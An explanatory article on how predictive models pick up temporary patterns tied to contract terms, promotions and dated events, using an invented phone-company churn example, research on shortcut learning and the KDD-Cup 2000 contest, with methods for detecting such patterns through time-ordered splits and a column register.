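# Temporary patterns in training data: how models come to rely on contract terms and past events, and how to detect and prevent it

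## What it means for a predictive feature to be temporary

A predictive model is a computer program that uses records of past cases to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will return to hospital. This works as long as new cases resemble the past ones in the ways the model depends on. Sometimes the records come from an unusual period, when a promotion is running, a relief programme is in force after a disaster, or a large batch of contracts is about to expire. One column of the data may predict the outcome very well while that condition lasts. Once it ends, the column either no longer helps predict the outcome or makes the wrong outcome seem more likely.

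A *temporary pattern* is a relation between a feature (a column of the input data) and the outcome that holds in the training period because of a condition that can end. The pattern is a *contractual artefact* if that condition is a contract term or a rule about contracts. Such a pattern comes from the term or rule, not from any lasting trait of the people who signed the contract.

### An invented example

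A hypothetical phone company with 100,000 customers wants to predict who will leave within 60 days, so that its staff can call those people with a better offer. After a network failure some time ago, the company gave 10,000 customers a discounted 24-month contract, which has its own code in the billing system. The company trains its model on data from the months when those contracts end. In that period, 40% of the customers with the code leave, compared with 5% of the rest.

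A year later the company again has 100,000 customers, because new customers have replaced those who left. It still has 6,000 of the coded customers, and only 3% of them leave, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | Customers | Leave within 60 days | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training period, with the code | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Training period, without it | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5% |
| A year later, with the code | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |
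| A year later, without it | 94,000 | 4,700 | 5% |

In the training period, customers with the code make up a tenth of the customer base but 4,000 of the 8,500 leavers, or 47%. Staff who called only those customers would reach almost half of the people about to leave. A year later, the same policy would reach 180 of 4,880 leavers, or under 4%. Making the same 6,000 calls to customers picked at random would reach more leavers, about 293.

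The sign of the relation has reversed because the people inclined to leave have gone. Marketing researchers call this a sorting effect. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, work through a cohort of 10,000 subscribers in which one third renew each year with probability 0.9 and two thirds with probability 0.5. No individual's probability changes, but the share of the remaining cohort that leaves falls from 37% at the first renewal to 31%, 25% and then 20%, because the customers more likely to leave tend to go early. Extending the calculation by two renewals gives about 14%. Compared with a group that steadily loses 15% a year, membership of this cohort would start as a strong sign of leaving and end as a weak sign of staying.

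The invented company sees the same change within a year because its contract kept people from leaving for 24 months. Without it, they would have left a few at a time, but instead they all became free to leave at once.

Real telecom data follow much the same pattern. *The Effect of Shortening Lock-In Periods in Telecommunication Services* (Yang, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2020) uses a sample of 100,000 households from a large provider of bundled television, internet and telephone service, with records from April to October 2013. New customers signed for 24 months and paid a penalty for leaving early. Few left in the first 12 months. Departures clustered around month 24, when the penalty ended, though some customers left a month earlier because a competitor had offered free months of service to cover what they still owed.

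Rules about contracts can shift the timing of such a cluster of departures. Yang and colleagues report that Canadian carriers sold three-year mobile contracts until the national regulator capped contract length at 24 months in 2013. A model trained on the older contracts could have learned to expect departures around month 36. The study is evidence that data contain patterns of this kind, but it concerns consumer welfare and doesn't show that a model ever failed because of one.

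### Features, labels and test data

Each row in the company's data describes one customer. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls such a row a labelled example, with one or more *features* and a *label*. The features are the inputs, here the contract code, the monthly bill and the number of complaints. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, in this case whether the customer left within 60 days. The model learns from the *training data*. The company holds back other rows as *test data*, to check the model on customers who were not used in training. The standard method, *average-loss training* (also called empirical risk minimisation), picks the model with the lowest mean error on the training data and does not account for how long the relation between a feature and the label will last.

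The usual test also fails to reveal that the code is only temporarily predictive. Suppose the company shuffles its rows and holds back a random fifth of them. Those rows come from the same months as the training rows, so 40% of the coded customers among them leave too, and the code easily passes the test. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that data don't naturally come shuffled; researchers shuffle them. Shuffling makes the training and test data more alike, but it destroys information about which relations stay stable when conditions change. They propose keeping the data in separate *environments*, meaning periods, sites or sources within which the conditions of collection were the same. The simplest way to preserve the difference between periods is a *time-ordered split*, in which the model is trained on earlier records and tested on later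 ones.

The choice of score also matters, because accuracy can hide the loss of a useful pattern. The crude rule "everyone with the code will leave and everyone else will stay" is correct for 89,500 of 100,000 customers in the training period and for 89,480 a year later. By then the rule is useless for finding leavers, but its accuracy has barely changed because most customers have no code and most of those customers stay.

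Two other measures change more. *AUC* is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (a leaver) above a random negative one (a stayer), counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The code alone has an AUC of 0.70 in the training period and 0.49 a year later. Even this drop understates the reversal, because only 6% of customers still have the code. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, shows the reversal much more clearly. For the crude rule, that subgroup is the customers with the code, and accuracy on them falls from 40% to 3%.

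### Core and spurious features

A *core feature* stays related to the outcome in the conditions where the company will use the model. A *spurious feature* adds predictive information in training but not in those conditions. For the phone company, repeated complaints about the service might be a core feature, if unhappy customers tend to leave in any year.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make the distinction exact. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and call the outcome y. Their definition is a pair of conditions on conditional independence, which in terms of probabilities amounts to this:

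- In training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core).
- In use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

In the training period, someone who already knows how often a customer has complained can still improve the forecast by looking up the contract code. In use, the code should add nothing to what the complaints already predict. A spurious feature such as the contract code may still correlate with the outcome in use, but only through its correlation with the core feature, which here is how often the customer has complained.

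The phone company's case is worse than the definition requires. A year later, its code is still predictive, since 3% is not 5%, but in the opposite direction. If the code had only stopped being predictive, a model that relied on it would be adding noise to its ranking. Instead, the model puts some of the company's safest customers at the top of the list of people to call.

An experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates how much accuracy a model can lose when a correlation reverses. They trained a neural network to tell images of low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and flipped a random quarter of the labels so that shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment.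 A network trained to minimise average loss was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would have scored 50%. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored about 73% on both.

The network had learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. A temporary pattern is a property of the data, and it leads to a shortcut only if a trained model uses it. Learning algorithms often do use such patterns.

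Tanaka and colleagues found a shortcut in a less artificial setting. Their models predict which of two optimisation methods will do better on a given mathematical problem. They altered the test problems in a way that changed many of the measured features without changing how either method behaved. The R² of a model with all the features (a measure of how much of the variation in the outcome the predictions explain) dropped from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only features the alteration could not affect scored 0.45 before and after. A team that compared the two models only on the unaltered problems would have rejected the sounder one because it scored much lower there.

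### Other meanings of "spurious"

In the older statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and the link is due to chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that machine-learning researchers mostly use other standards. Some call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, some because it fails to generalise to new data, some because a human would not use it, and some because relying on it does harm. The phone company's problem is a failure to generalise, and from here on "spurious" refers only to correlations that fail in this way.

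Bell and Wang rightly complain that researchers who use this sense rarely specify which new data they mean. No correlation holds under every conceivable condition, so without some limit every correlation would count as spurious. For a temporary pattern, the limit is simply the period in which the company means to use the model.

Whether a feature causes an outcome does not determine how long it will help predict that outcome. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both and neither affects the other, yet each will help predict the other for as long as there is a moon. The contract code's relation to leaving was at least partly causal in the training period, because the end of a contract frees people to leave, but that relation was gone within a year. A company that kept only causal features might well have kept the contract code.

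### Overfitting, leakage and drift

Models fail on new data for several other reasons, which call for different remedies.

*Overfitting* to chance means learning an accident of the particular sample, and such a pattern tends to disappear in fresh customers from the same period. Among 10,000 customers with a true leaving rate of 40%, luck would typically shift the observed rate by about half a percentage point. The gap between the coded customers and the rest is 35 points, so luck did not produce it, and more data from the same months would show it again.

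*Leakage* is the use in training or testing of information that would not be available when a real prediction is made. The standard account, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012), defines it as using information about the target that the modeller should not legitimately have. The contract code is legitimate because the billing system holds it on the day of the prediction. A column with the date of the final bill would be leakage, since staff fill it in only after a customer has left. *Point-in-time data*, which are stored as they were known at each past date and without later corrections, protect against leakage of this kind but don't stop a model from relying on the contract code, which was correct on every date.

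Unlike a temporary feature, a leaked feature may also never have had any value. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a column of random categories to eight datasets and replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, test rows included. The column was meaningless, but it raised the measured AUC by 2.42 percentage points on average, and by 5.87 points in a follow-up with one type of model and only about two rows per category. That gain was never real, whereas the phone company's code produced a real gain for a time.

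*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) uses "leakage" more broadly, to include cases where a variable is informative during training but missing once the model is in use. It likens these cases to shortcut learning and grants that one could call them learning the wrong thing. It prefers "leakage" because the result is an overestimate of how well the model generalises. These cases do produce an overestimate, but the narrower usage seems more practical, because checking when each value became known will uncover the final-bill date but never the contract code.

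*Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Shift that happens over time is usually called drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a change between two moments in the joint distribution of features and label. Drift is "virtual" if the mix of inputs changes and "real" if the relation between inputs and label changes. The phone company has both virtual drift, because the share of customers with the code falls from 10% to 6%, and real drift, because their leaving rate falls from 40% to 3%. The company can see the first change at once but must wait 60 days for the labels to see the second.

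The end of a temporary pattern is therefore a case of drift, but one with an identifiable cause and often a known date. If customers slowly come to care less about call minutes and more about data allowances, that is ordinary drift, and nobody could have known in advance when it would happen. With the coded contracts, the company knew from the day each one was signed which month it would expire.

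A fading relation is hard to classify without a known condition of this sort. *After the Party* (2026) examined listings of add-on "skills" for the AI agent OpenClaw and retested seven features that had been associated with a listing's staying visible in a sample from March. Among 65,175 listings from June, six of the seven relations still pointed the same way, but only three held up after correction for multiple testing. The other three had shrunk to almost nothing, and the relation with download counts had reversed. After adjustment for the skill's age, only the inclusion of scripts still had a clearly positive relation with staying visible. The March sample was a selected one, and the reversal has not been linked to a contract or event, so it could be an accident of the sample, ordinary drift or a temporary pattern.

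## Why learning algorithms pick up temporary patterns

Average-loss training gives each candidate model f a single score on n past cases:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x stands for a case's features and y for its label, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, no matter how soon the feature's relation to the label will end. It favours the contract code, for example, because in the phone company's training months a model that uses the code has a lower average loss than one that doesn't.

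Relying on the code also improves a model's score when it is tested on shuffled rows, for the same reason. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss for a family of regression models. This implies that such reliance can improve a model's score on data like its training data.

More rows from the same months would not help. With a million coded customers instead of 10,000, the company could estimate their 40% leaving rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, but a year later that estimate would still be 37 points too high.

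### A decision tree's first split

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. To choose the first question, the training algorithm tries every one the columns allow and keeps the one that makes the labels within the two resulting groups most uniform. A common measure is *Gini impurity*, the chance that two random draws from a group (with replacement) have different labels. If a share p of the group leaves, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone has the same label and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

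Suppose that 10,000 of the phone company's customers complained in the training period and 20% of them left. That makes 2,000 leavers, so the other 6,500 come from the 90,000 customers who did not complain, a rate of 7.22%. The algorithm weights each group's impurity by its share of the customers:

- **No split:** 2 × 0.085 × 0.915 = 0.1556
- **Split on the contract code:** 0.1 × (2 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 0.9 × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0480 + 0.0855 = 0.1335
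- **Split on complaints:** 0.1 × (2 × 0.20 × 0.80) + 0.9 × (2 × 0.0722 × 0.9278) = 0.0320 + 0.1206 = 0.1526

Splitting on the code lowers the impurity by 0.0221, and splitting on complaints lowers it by 0.0029, so the tree splits on the code first. If a share q of customers has a feature, splitting on it lowers the impurity by 2q(1 − q) times the square of the gap in leaving rates between customers with and without the feature. Each feature here marks a tenth of the customers, so the two reductions differ only because of the gap, which is 35 percentage points for the code and about 13 for complaints.

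A tree trained a year later would start with a different split, because the code would lower the impurity only from 0.09284 to 0.09279. If 10,000 customers complained that year too and 20% of them left, splitting on complaints would lower it to 0.0878. But the old tree still sends every customer with the code into a branch where 40% used to leave, and its later splits can only divide that group further.

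A model can rely on temporary patterns even when its data also includes durable columns. Tanaka and colleagues built models to predict which optimisation method will do better on a problem. For one pair of methods, features based only on the ranking of the values sampled from each problem gave an R² of 0.66 both before and after the researchers altered the test problems. When they added features that the alteration could distort, R² on the altered problems was at most 0.25, because the model relied heavily on those features even though the durable ones were still available.

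### Simplicity bias in neural networks

The tree uses the contract code because the code predicts better in the training months. A neural network can rely on a feature more than the feature's predictive value justifies. It passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. Gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the weights in many small steps that each reduce the loss.

Researchers had credited part of the success of neural networks to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of this procedure to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can also be harmful. They defined the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A yes-or-no contract code, which needs one cut-off, is therefore simpler than a measurement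 on which the two classes alternate in five bands, which needs four.

In their image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, yet four standard networks trained on the full pictures relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs among the test pictures had essentially no effect on these networks' output, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

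The effect was even stronger on artificial data. A network trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature could give 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature, so they had enough capacity to learn the complex ones.

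Shah and colleagues built these datasets to expose the effect and only conjectured that it holds more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and reports that networks, judged by their strongest internal components, generally learn the photograph. Networks therefore seem to miss the harder feature completely less often than the 2020 experiments suggested. A network can also learn a feature but give it too little weight.

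Temporary patterns are often simple in this sense, because an organisation that runs a promotion or a relief programme usually records it as a code, a flag or a date. The signs of lasting dissatisfaction with a phone service are weaker and spread over call times, complaints and changes in usage.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this preference is based on how a network's errors drive its learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a fuller theory for the loss function most often used in classification.

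Label each leaver +1 and each stayer −1, and multiply the label by the network's score for that customer. The result, the margin m, is positive when the network is right and large when it is confidently right. The logistic loss and its slope are:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

slope = −1 / (1 + e^m)

The size of the slope determines how strongly a case influences the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and under 0.007 at a margin of 5. Early in training, all cases have about equal influence, and the weight on the strongest feature grows fastest because most cases push it in the same direction. As the margins of those cases rise, their influence shrinks on every weight in the network, including the weights that would have picked up a second useful feature. That feature remains half learned. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, for two interacting features in a simplified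 network, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can get every move right by following the arrows. It then has no errors left to learn chess from, even though the book contains all the games it would need.

In their test on real photographs, a network had to sort 162,000 pictures of celebrities into blond and dark-haired. Only 1,387 showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men. Changing the training penalty to stop one feature from starving another raised that figure to 83.2%, so the photographs had contained enough information to classify most blond men correctly. The researchers point out that starvation can also be useful, because a network that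 ignores weak features is less likely to overfit, provided the dominant feature lasts.

This probably applies only in part to the phone company. Since 60% of coded customers stay, a network that relies on the code alone keeps making errors, which it can still reduce by using the complaints column. Starvation is a greater risk when the temporary condition almost completely determines the outcome. An example is a relief programme that suspends all loan payments, because nobody enrolled in it could miss one.

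Exceptions also matter because they pull harder on the network as it comes to rely on a shortcut. If 90 of 100 training cases fit the shortcut and 10 contradict it, the 90 start with a combined pull of 45 and the 10 with a pull of 5. Once the network relies on the shortcut, with margins of 5 on the cases that fit and −5 on the exceptions, the pull of the 90 falls to 0.6 and that of the 10 rises to 9.9. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this reversal can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. If so, gradient starvation should be worst when the training period contains no counterexamples.

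### Shortcuts in tasks that should be easy

The simplicity bias explanation assumes that the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models use spurious features even when the core feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly. In a standard example, a model uses the background to tell cows from camels because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The paper identifies two causes, which it calls geometric and statistical skews.

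The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still put every training case a set distance on the correct side of the boundary. In the paper's image data, the weights needed for this grew with the number of cases. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape needs large weights because it must fit every case by shape. A classifier that also uses the background can have smaller weights, because the background separates the typical cases and shape is needed only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

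Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all cases. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.04, that weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so cases that started at the required margin of 1 are misclassified.

The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the first step, all cases contribute equally to the gradient, so the weight on the background changes in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases in which the background agrees with the label. This value is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 0.5. Later steps can undo this change, but by then the gradients are much smaller. The background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time,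 so halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

To isolate the statistical effect, the researchers built a balanced set of images and then copied the typical cases until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying added no new images, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the spurious feature. A company creates a similar imbalance when it pools data from many months of a promotion with data from a few ordinary months.

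These theorems cover linear models, although the experiments used neural networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a nonlinear problem. In an XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative by itself and a single spurious feature is easier to learn.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

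*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that the studies of simplicity and starvation had not separated. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input.

They generated artificial datasets of 3,200 training cases with two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was right at most that often. They enlarged the shortcut's numerical signal relative to the core feature's and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied on the enlarged shortcut more than the best classifier did. With a signal 64 times as large, the networks did so even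 when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear models showed little. Using an approximation for wide networks with a single hidden layer, they also proved that linear networks don't have the bias, while networks with a standard nonlinear unit, the ReLU, do.

Researchers found similar results with photographs when they trained a network to classify birds whose shape matched the label 99% of the time. As they strengthened the link between background and label, the network's accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their label fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have. That accuracy rose again when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

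In this framework, repeating a feature makes it more available. That could matter a great deal for business records, because a table may describe one contract in five columns: a code, a discount, a start date, an end date and the number of months remaining. All five would carry the same temporary fact, while complaints have only one column. Hermann and colleagues tested artificial data and images, so applying this to billing tables is a reasonable guess. A column's units could also matter, though not to a decision tree, which splits in the same place whether a discount is in pounds or pence.

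Later work suggests that a feature's availability is hard to measure separately from its correlation with the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with that correlation. The measure also failed to detect a shortcut that a network learned late, after it had learned another, so a low score is weak evidence that a column is safe.

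### When more data helps and when it does not

People often recommend more data as a cure for shortcuts, and sometimes it works. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which has two parts:

total length = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label, given the model

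N is the number of training cases. With few cases, the first part, which penalizes complexity, dominates, and a crude rule is chosen. As N grows, better prediction of the labels can justify a more complicated model. More data therefore moves the choice from a simple shortcut to a core feature, as long as the core feature predicts the training labels better.

More data has the opposite effect when spurious information improves predictions beyond what the core feature allows. Past some number of cases, the shortest description includes the spurious information as well. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of digits with spurious colours and small watermarks, and the features that networks relied on changed in the order the theory predicted.

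The contract code belongs to the harmful case, even with very little data. In the training period, knowing the code saves about 0.065 bits per customer compared with knowing only the overall leaving rate. Even if the rule took 100 bits to describe, the total saving would exceed that after about 1,550 customers, and the company has 100,000. More data helps only if it comes from conditions in which the code is related to leaving in a different way.

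### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

Unlike in the cases so far, the training data sometimes give the algorithm no reason to favour one feature over another. Suppose that the phone company's network failure hit a single district and that the company gave the special contract to everyone who lived there and only to them. A model could then rely on the district, the code or any mixture of the two and produce the same results on every row from the training period. These models would make different predictions once new customers moved into the district without the contract.

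D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as a network's random starting weights, then determine which model the team gets. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the best model for the training data has to use the spurious feature, which is the phone company's original problem.

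An epidemic simulation is a simple example. The early growth of infections depends on the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the length of the infectious period. Many combinations of the two values give the same difference and fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

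D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients, producing 15 versions with similar scores. The records mix signs of illness with traces of hospital routine. For example, most patients have a key blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other hours. The researchers warn that such routines may be specific to one institution and are likely to change over time. They argue that underspecification leaves it unclear how much the model relies on them. Findings from inspecting one version may therefore not apply to the next, even after retraining on the same data.

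### Features unrelated to the outcome

In all these accounts, models pick up temporary patterns because of a correlation in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also learn features that are uncorrelated with the label.

The mechanism depends on ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. During training, many of these units each come to respond almost entirely to one class. Only the cases that activate a unit change its weights, so nearly all the changes come from that class. If those cases have some background feature with a positive average value, the unit's weight on it grows, even when the other class has the feature just as often. In a linear network, both classes contribute and their effects cancel out. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their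 two-layer model, the error on familiar data approaches zero while the error after a shift in the background stays high. The shifted background lowers the units' inputs, which also weakens their response to the core feature.

For their main experimental argument, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy the internal representations of large, robust image models. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar images, but on five sets of shifted images they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Any spurious correlations in the originals' representations should have affected both the originals and the copies, so the researchers conclude that something else causes the remaining gap. That seems right, but the evidence that contamination is the cause is weaker. It consists of the two-layer theory, simulations and signs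 of the same one-sided activation in larger networks. The researchers list more realistic data and more complicated networks as future work.

The theory is compatible with the others' explanations for the phone company's contract code, which correlates strongly with leaving, but it adds a risk for columns that look harmless. Suppose a promotion puts the same average credit on the bills of leavers and stayers. The credit doesn't help predict who leaves, but a network might still mix it into the units that respond to complaints. If it did, the model would treat complaints differently once the promotion ended. A team that screened its columns by their correlation with leaving would have no reason to check the credit.

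## Tracing each column to the contract terms and events behind it

Correlations alone won't reveal every risky column, so a team also has to find out how the data was produced. For each column, it needs to know who or what writes the values, which contract or rule determines them, and when that rule starts and stops applying. The team records these facts in a *column register*, with one row per column. An *events calendar* lists the promotions, policy changes, system changes and outside events from the years the data covers. By comparing the two, the team can find columns that depend on a condition likely to end while the model is in use.

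Little of this information is in the data. A billing table contains a contract code but not the reason for the contract, and the people who know the reason may work in marketing or legal.

### A register for the phone company

Suppose the invented phone company's network failed in January 2023. The company sold the discounted 24-month contract in February and March 2023, so those contracts end in February and March 2025. The training data describe its customers on February 1, 2025 and record who left in the next 60 days. The company means to use the model until the end of March 2026. Part of its register might look like this:

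| Column | Who or what writes it | Contract or rule behind it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract code | Billing system, when a customer accepts the offer | Discounted contract sold after the network failure | February 2023 | March 2025, when the last of these contracts ends |
| Months left in minimum term | Billing system, every month | Exit fee in all fixed-term contracts | 2016 | No end date |
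| Monthly bill | Billing system, every month | Current price list | January 2024 | January 2026, when new prices start |
| Bill credit | Marketing staff, in bulk | Winter promotion | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Complaints in past 90 days | Call-centre staff | Complaints policy, which now counts web chats | September 2024 | No end date |
| Date of final bill | Billing staff, after a customer leaves | Procedure for closing accounts | 2016 | No end date |

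The team can start by checking dates. A column needs a closer look if the rule behind it changes or ends between the date of the column's oldest value in the training data and the last day the company plans to use the model.

This check flags the contract code, the monthly bill and the bill credit. The contracts behind the code end a year before the company stops using the model. The credit ends in April 2025. It could affect a neural network even if it doesn't correlate with leaving. The new price list will change everyone's bill in January 2026, though this may be harmless.

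The complaints column passes narrowly. Its counting rule changed in September 2024, and the oldest complaints in the training data are from November. If the company added rows from the summer of 2024, complaints would seem to jump in September only because staff had started to count web chats.

The date of the final bill also passes, but the team should drop it because the register's second column shows that it is leakage.

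The calendar is needed for events that have no column. Suppose a rival ran a campaign in March 2025 that paid the exit fees of anyone who switched. The company's data would not record the campaign, but more customers than usual would leave mid-contract. A model trained on that month would underestimate how much an exit fee normally deters customers from leaving.

Nobody will remember every event, so it helps to plot each column's average value and share of missing values by date. A sudden jump in either is a reason to ask colleagues what happened that week.

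### KDD-Cup 2000

Many analysts in the 2000 KDD-Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, mistook the effects of dates for facts about customers. *KDD-Cup 2000 Organizers' Report* (Kohavi, Brodley and colleagues, 2000) describes the contest, which used data from Gazelle.com, a small online retailer of legwear.

The shop opened to friends and family on January 30, 2000, and to the public at the end of February, with a television advertisement and a $10 discount. The organisers gave entrants the data from before April 1 and a calendar of marketing events, and kept the April data for testing.

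Two of the five questions were prediction tasks: whether a visitor would view another page, and which brand the visitor would look at next. The other three required written explanations. One of these was to explain what distinguished "heavy spenders", the organisers' term for customers who spent more than $12 on an average order.

Many of the 31 entrants in KDD-Cup 2000 noticed that heavy spending correlated with whether customers said they wanted email from the shop, Gazelle. When the organisers plotted the answers by date, they saw dramatic swings, because Gazelle had twice changed the default answer on its form. *KDD-Cup 2000* (Brodley and Kohavi, 2000), a set of slides on the results, dates these changes to February 28 and March 16 and describes the email answer as mostly an indirect predictor of time.

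The share of heavy spenders also changed as the shop went from its quiet opening through the launch promotion to steadier trade. Two columns that change at about the same time will correlate in the pooled data, even if they are unrelated on any given day.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Take 1,000 customers from an early period, of whom 70% accept email and 60% are heavy spenders, and 1,000 from a later period, when the figures are 30% and 30%. Assume that email and spending are unrelated within each period. In the pooled data, 510 of the 1,000 customers who accept email are heavy spenders (51%), compared with 390 of the 1,000 who don't (39%). In general, for two periods:

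gap = w(1 − w) × a × b / [p(1 − p)]

Here w is the share of customers from the first period, a is the change between periods in the share accepting email, b is the change in the share of heavy spenders, and p is the overall share accepting email. With the numbers above, the gap is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.25 = 0.12. The gap disappears if the analyst compares customers only with others from the same period.

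Entrants also reported that, of the customers who said on the registration form that they were buying for other people, 93% were heavy spenders. Brodley and Kohavi confirm the figure but explain that the answer only identifies people who registered before the form changed, because everyone who registered later has a blank in that column. Answers about children in the household led to a similar false discovery.

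The organisers' report dates the new form to February 26, but the slides date it to February 28. Conflicts like this are a good reason to record each date's source in the register. Here, checking which day the blanks begin could settle the date.

Few entrants realised that the shop started selling the Donna Karan brand only on February 26. Visitors could not have looked at it during the first 27 of the 62 days in the training data. A model that ignored this would underestimate interest in the brand in April, but probably not by much, because significant activity on the site began only on February 29.

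The $10 promotions had a less obvious effect. One code, MARCH1, was valid from March 1 to April 1, and another, FRIEND, from March 1 to April 30. Visitors from the coupon site Mycoupons bought something 8.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for all visitors, but they spent little. They also tended to look at American Essentials, a brand of mostly socks, which often cost less than the $10 coupon. The site a visitor came from was one of the best predictors of the brand they would view.

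The link between Mycoupons and socks would probably have weakened once there were no $10 coupons left. The test for the brand question could not have revealed this because, although it was time-ordered, it used visits from April 1 to 14, when FRIEND was still valid. The calendar did contain the relevant date, April 30.

According to Kohavi and colleagues, entrants who ignored the documentation on marketing events did not do well. One competitor complained that the problem was "too real". But the organisers don't report how much accuracy anyone lost by ignoring this documentation, and they scored the written answers partly on whether entrants had found the underlying causes. The contest is good evidence that dated events mislead skilled analysts, who spent about 200 hours each on their entries, but it doesn't show a model failing in use.

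### Rules that determine the rows

Contracts and rules can also determine which rows are in the data. An automated service called Keynote loaded Gazelle's home page three times a minute, day and night, which created about 125,000 sessions a month. The organisers removed these sessions from the two months of training data. There were about 250,000 of them, more than the 234,954 sessions that remained. If they had stayed in, a model might have learned mainly how Keynote behaved, and its predictions would then have gone wrong as soon as Gazelle cancelled the service.

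Analysts can introduce such a rule themselves. *Predicting contract churn/cancellation* (Dinkelmann, 2017), a Data Science Stack Exchange question reposted on a blog, describes a model that seemed excellent in testing but performed much worse on live data. The training data held 400,000 contracts with 300 features each, and 50,000 had been cancelled. The AUC was 0.98 on a random test split but 0.7 on 300,000 live contracts followed for two months.

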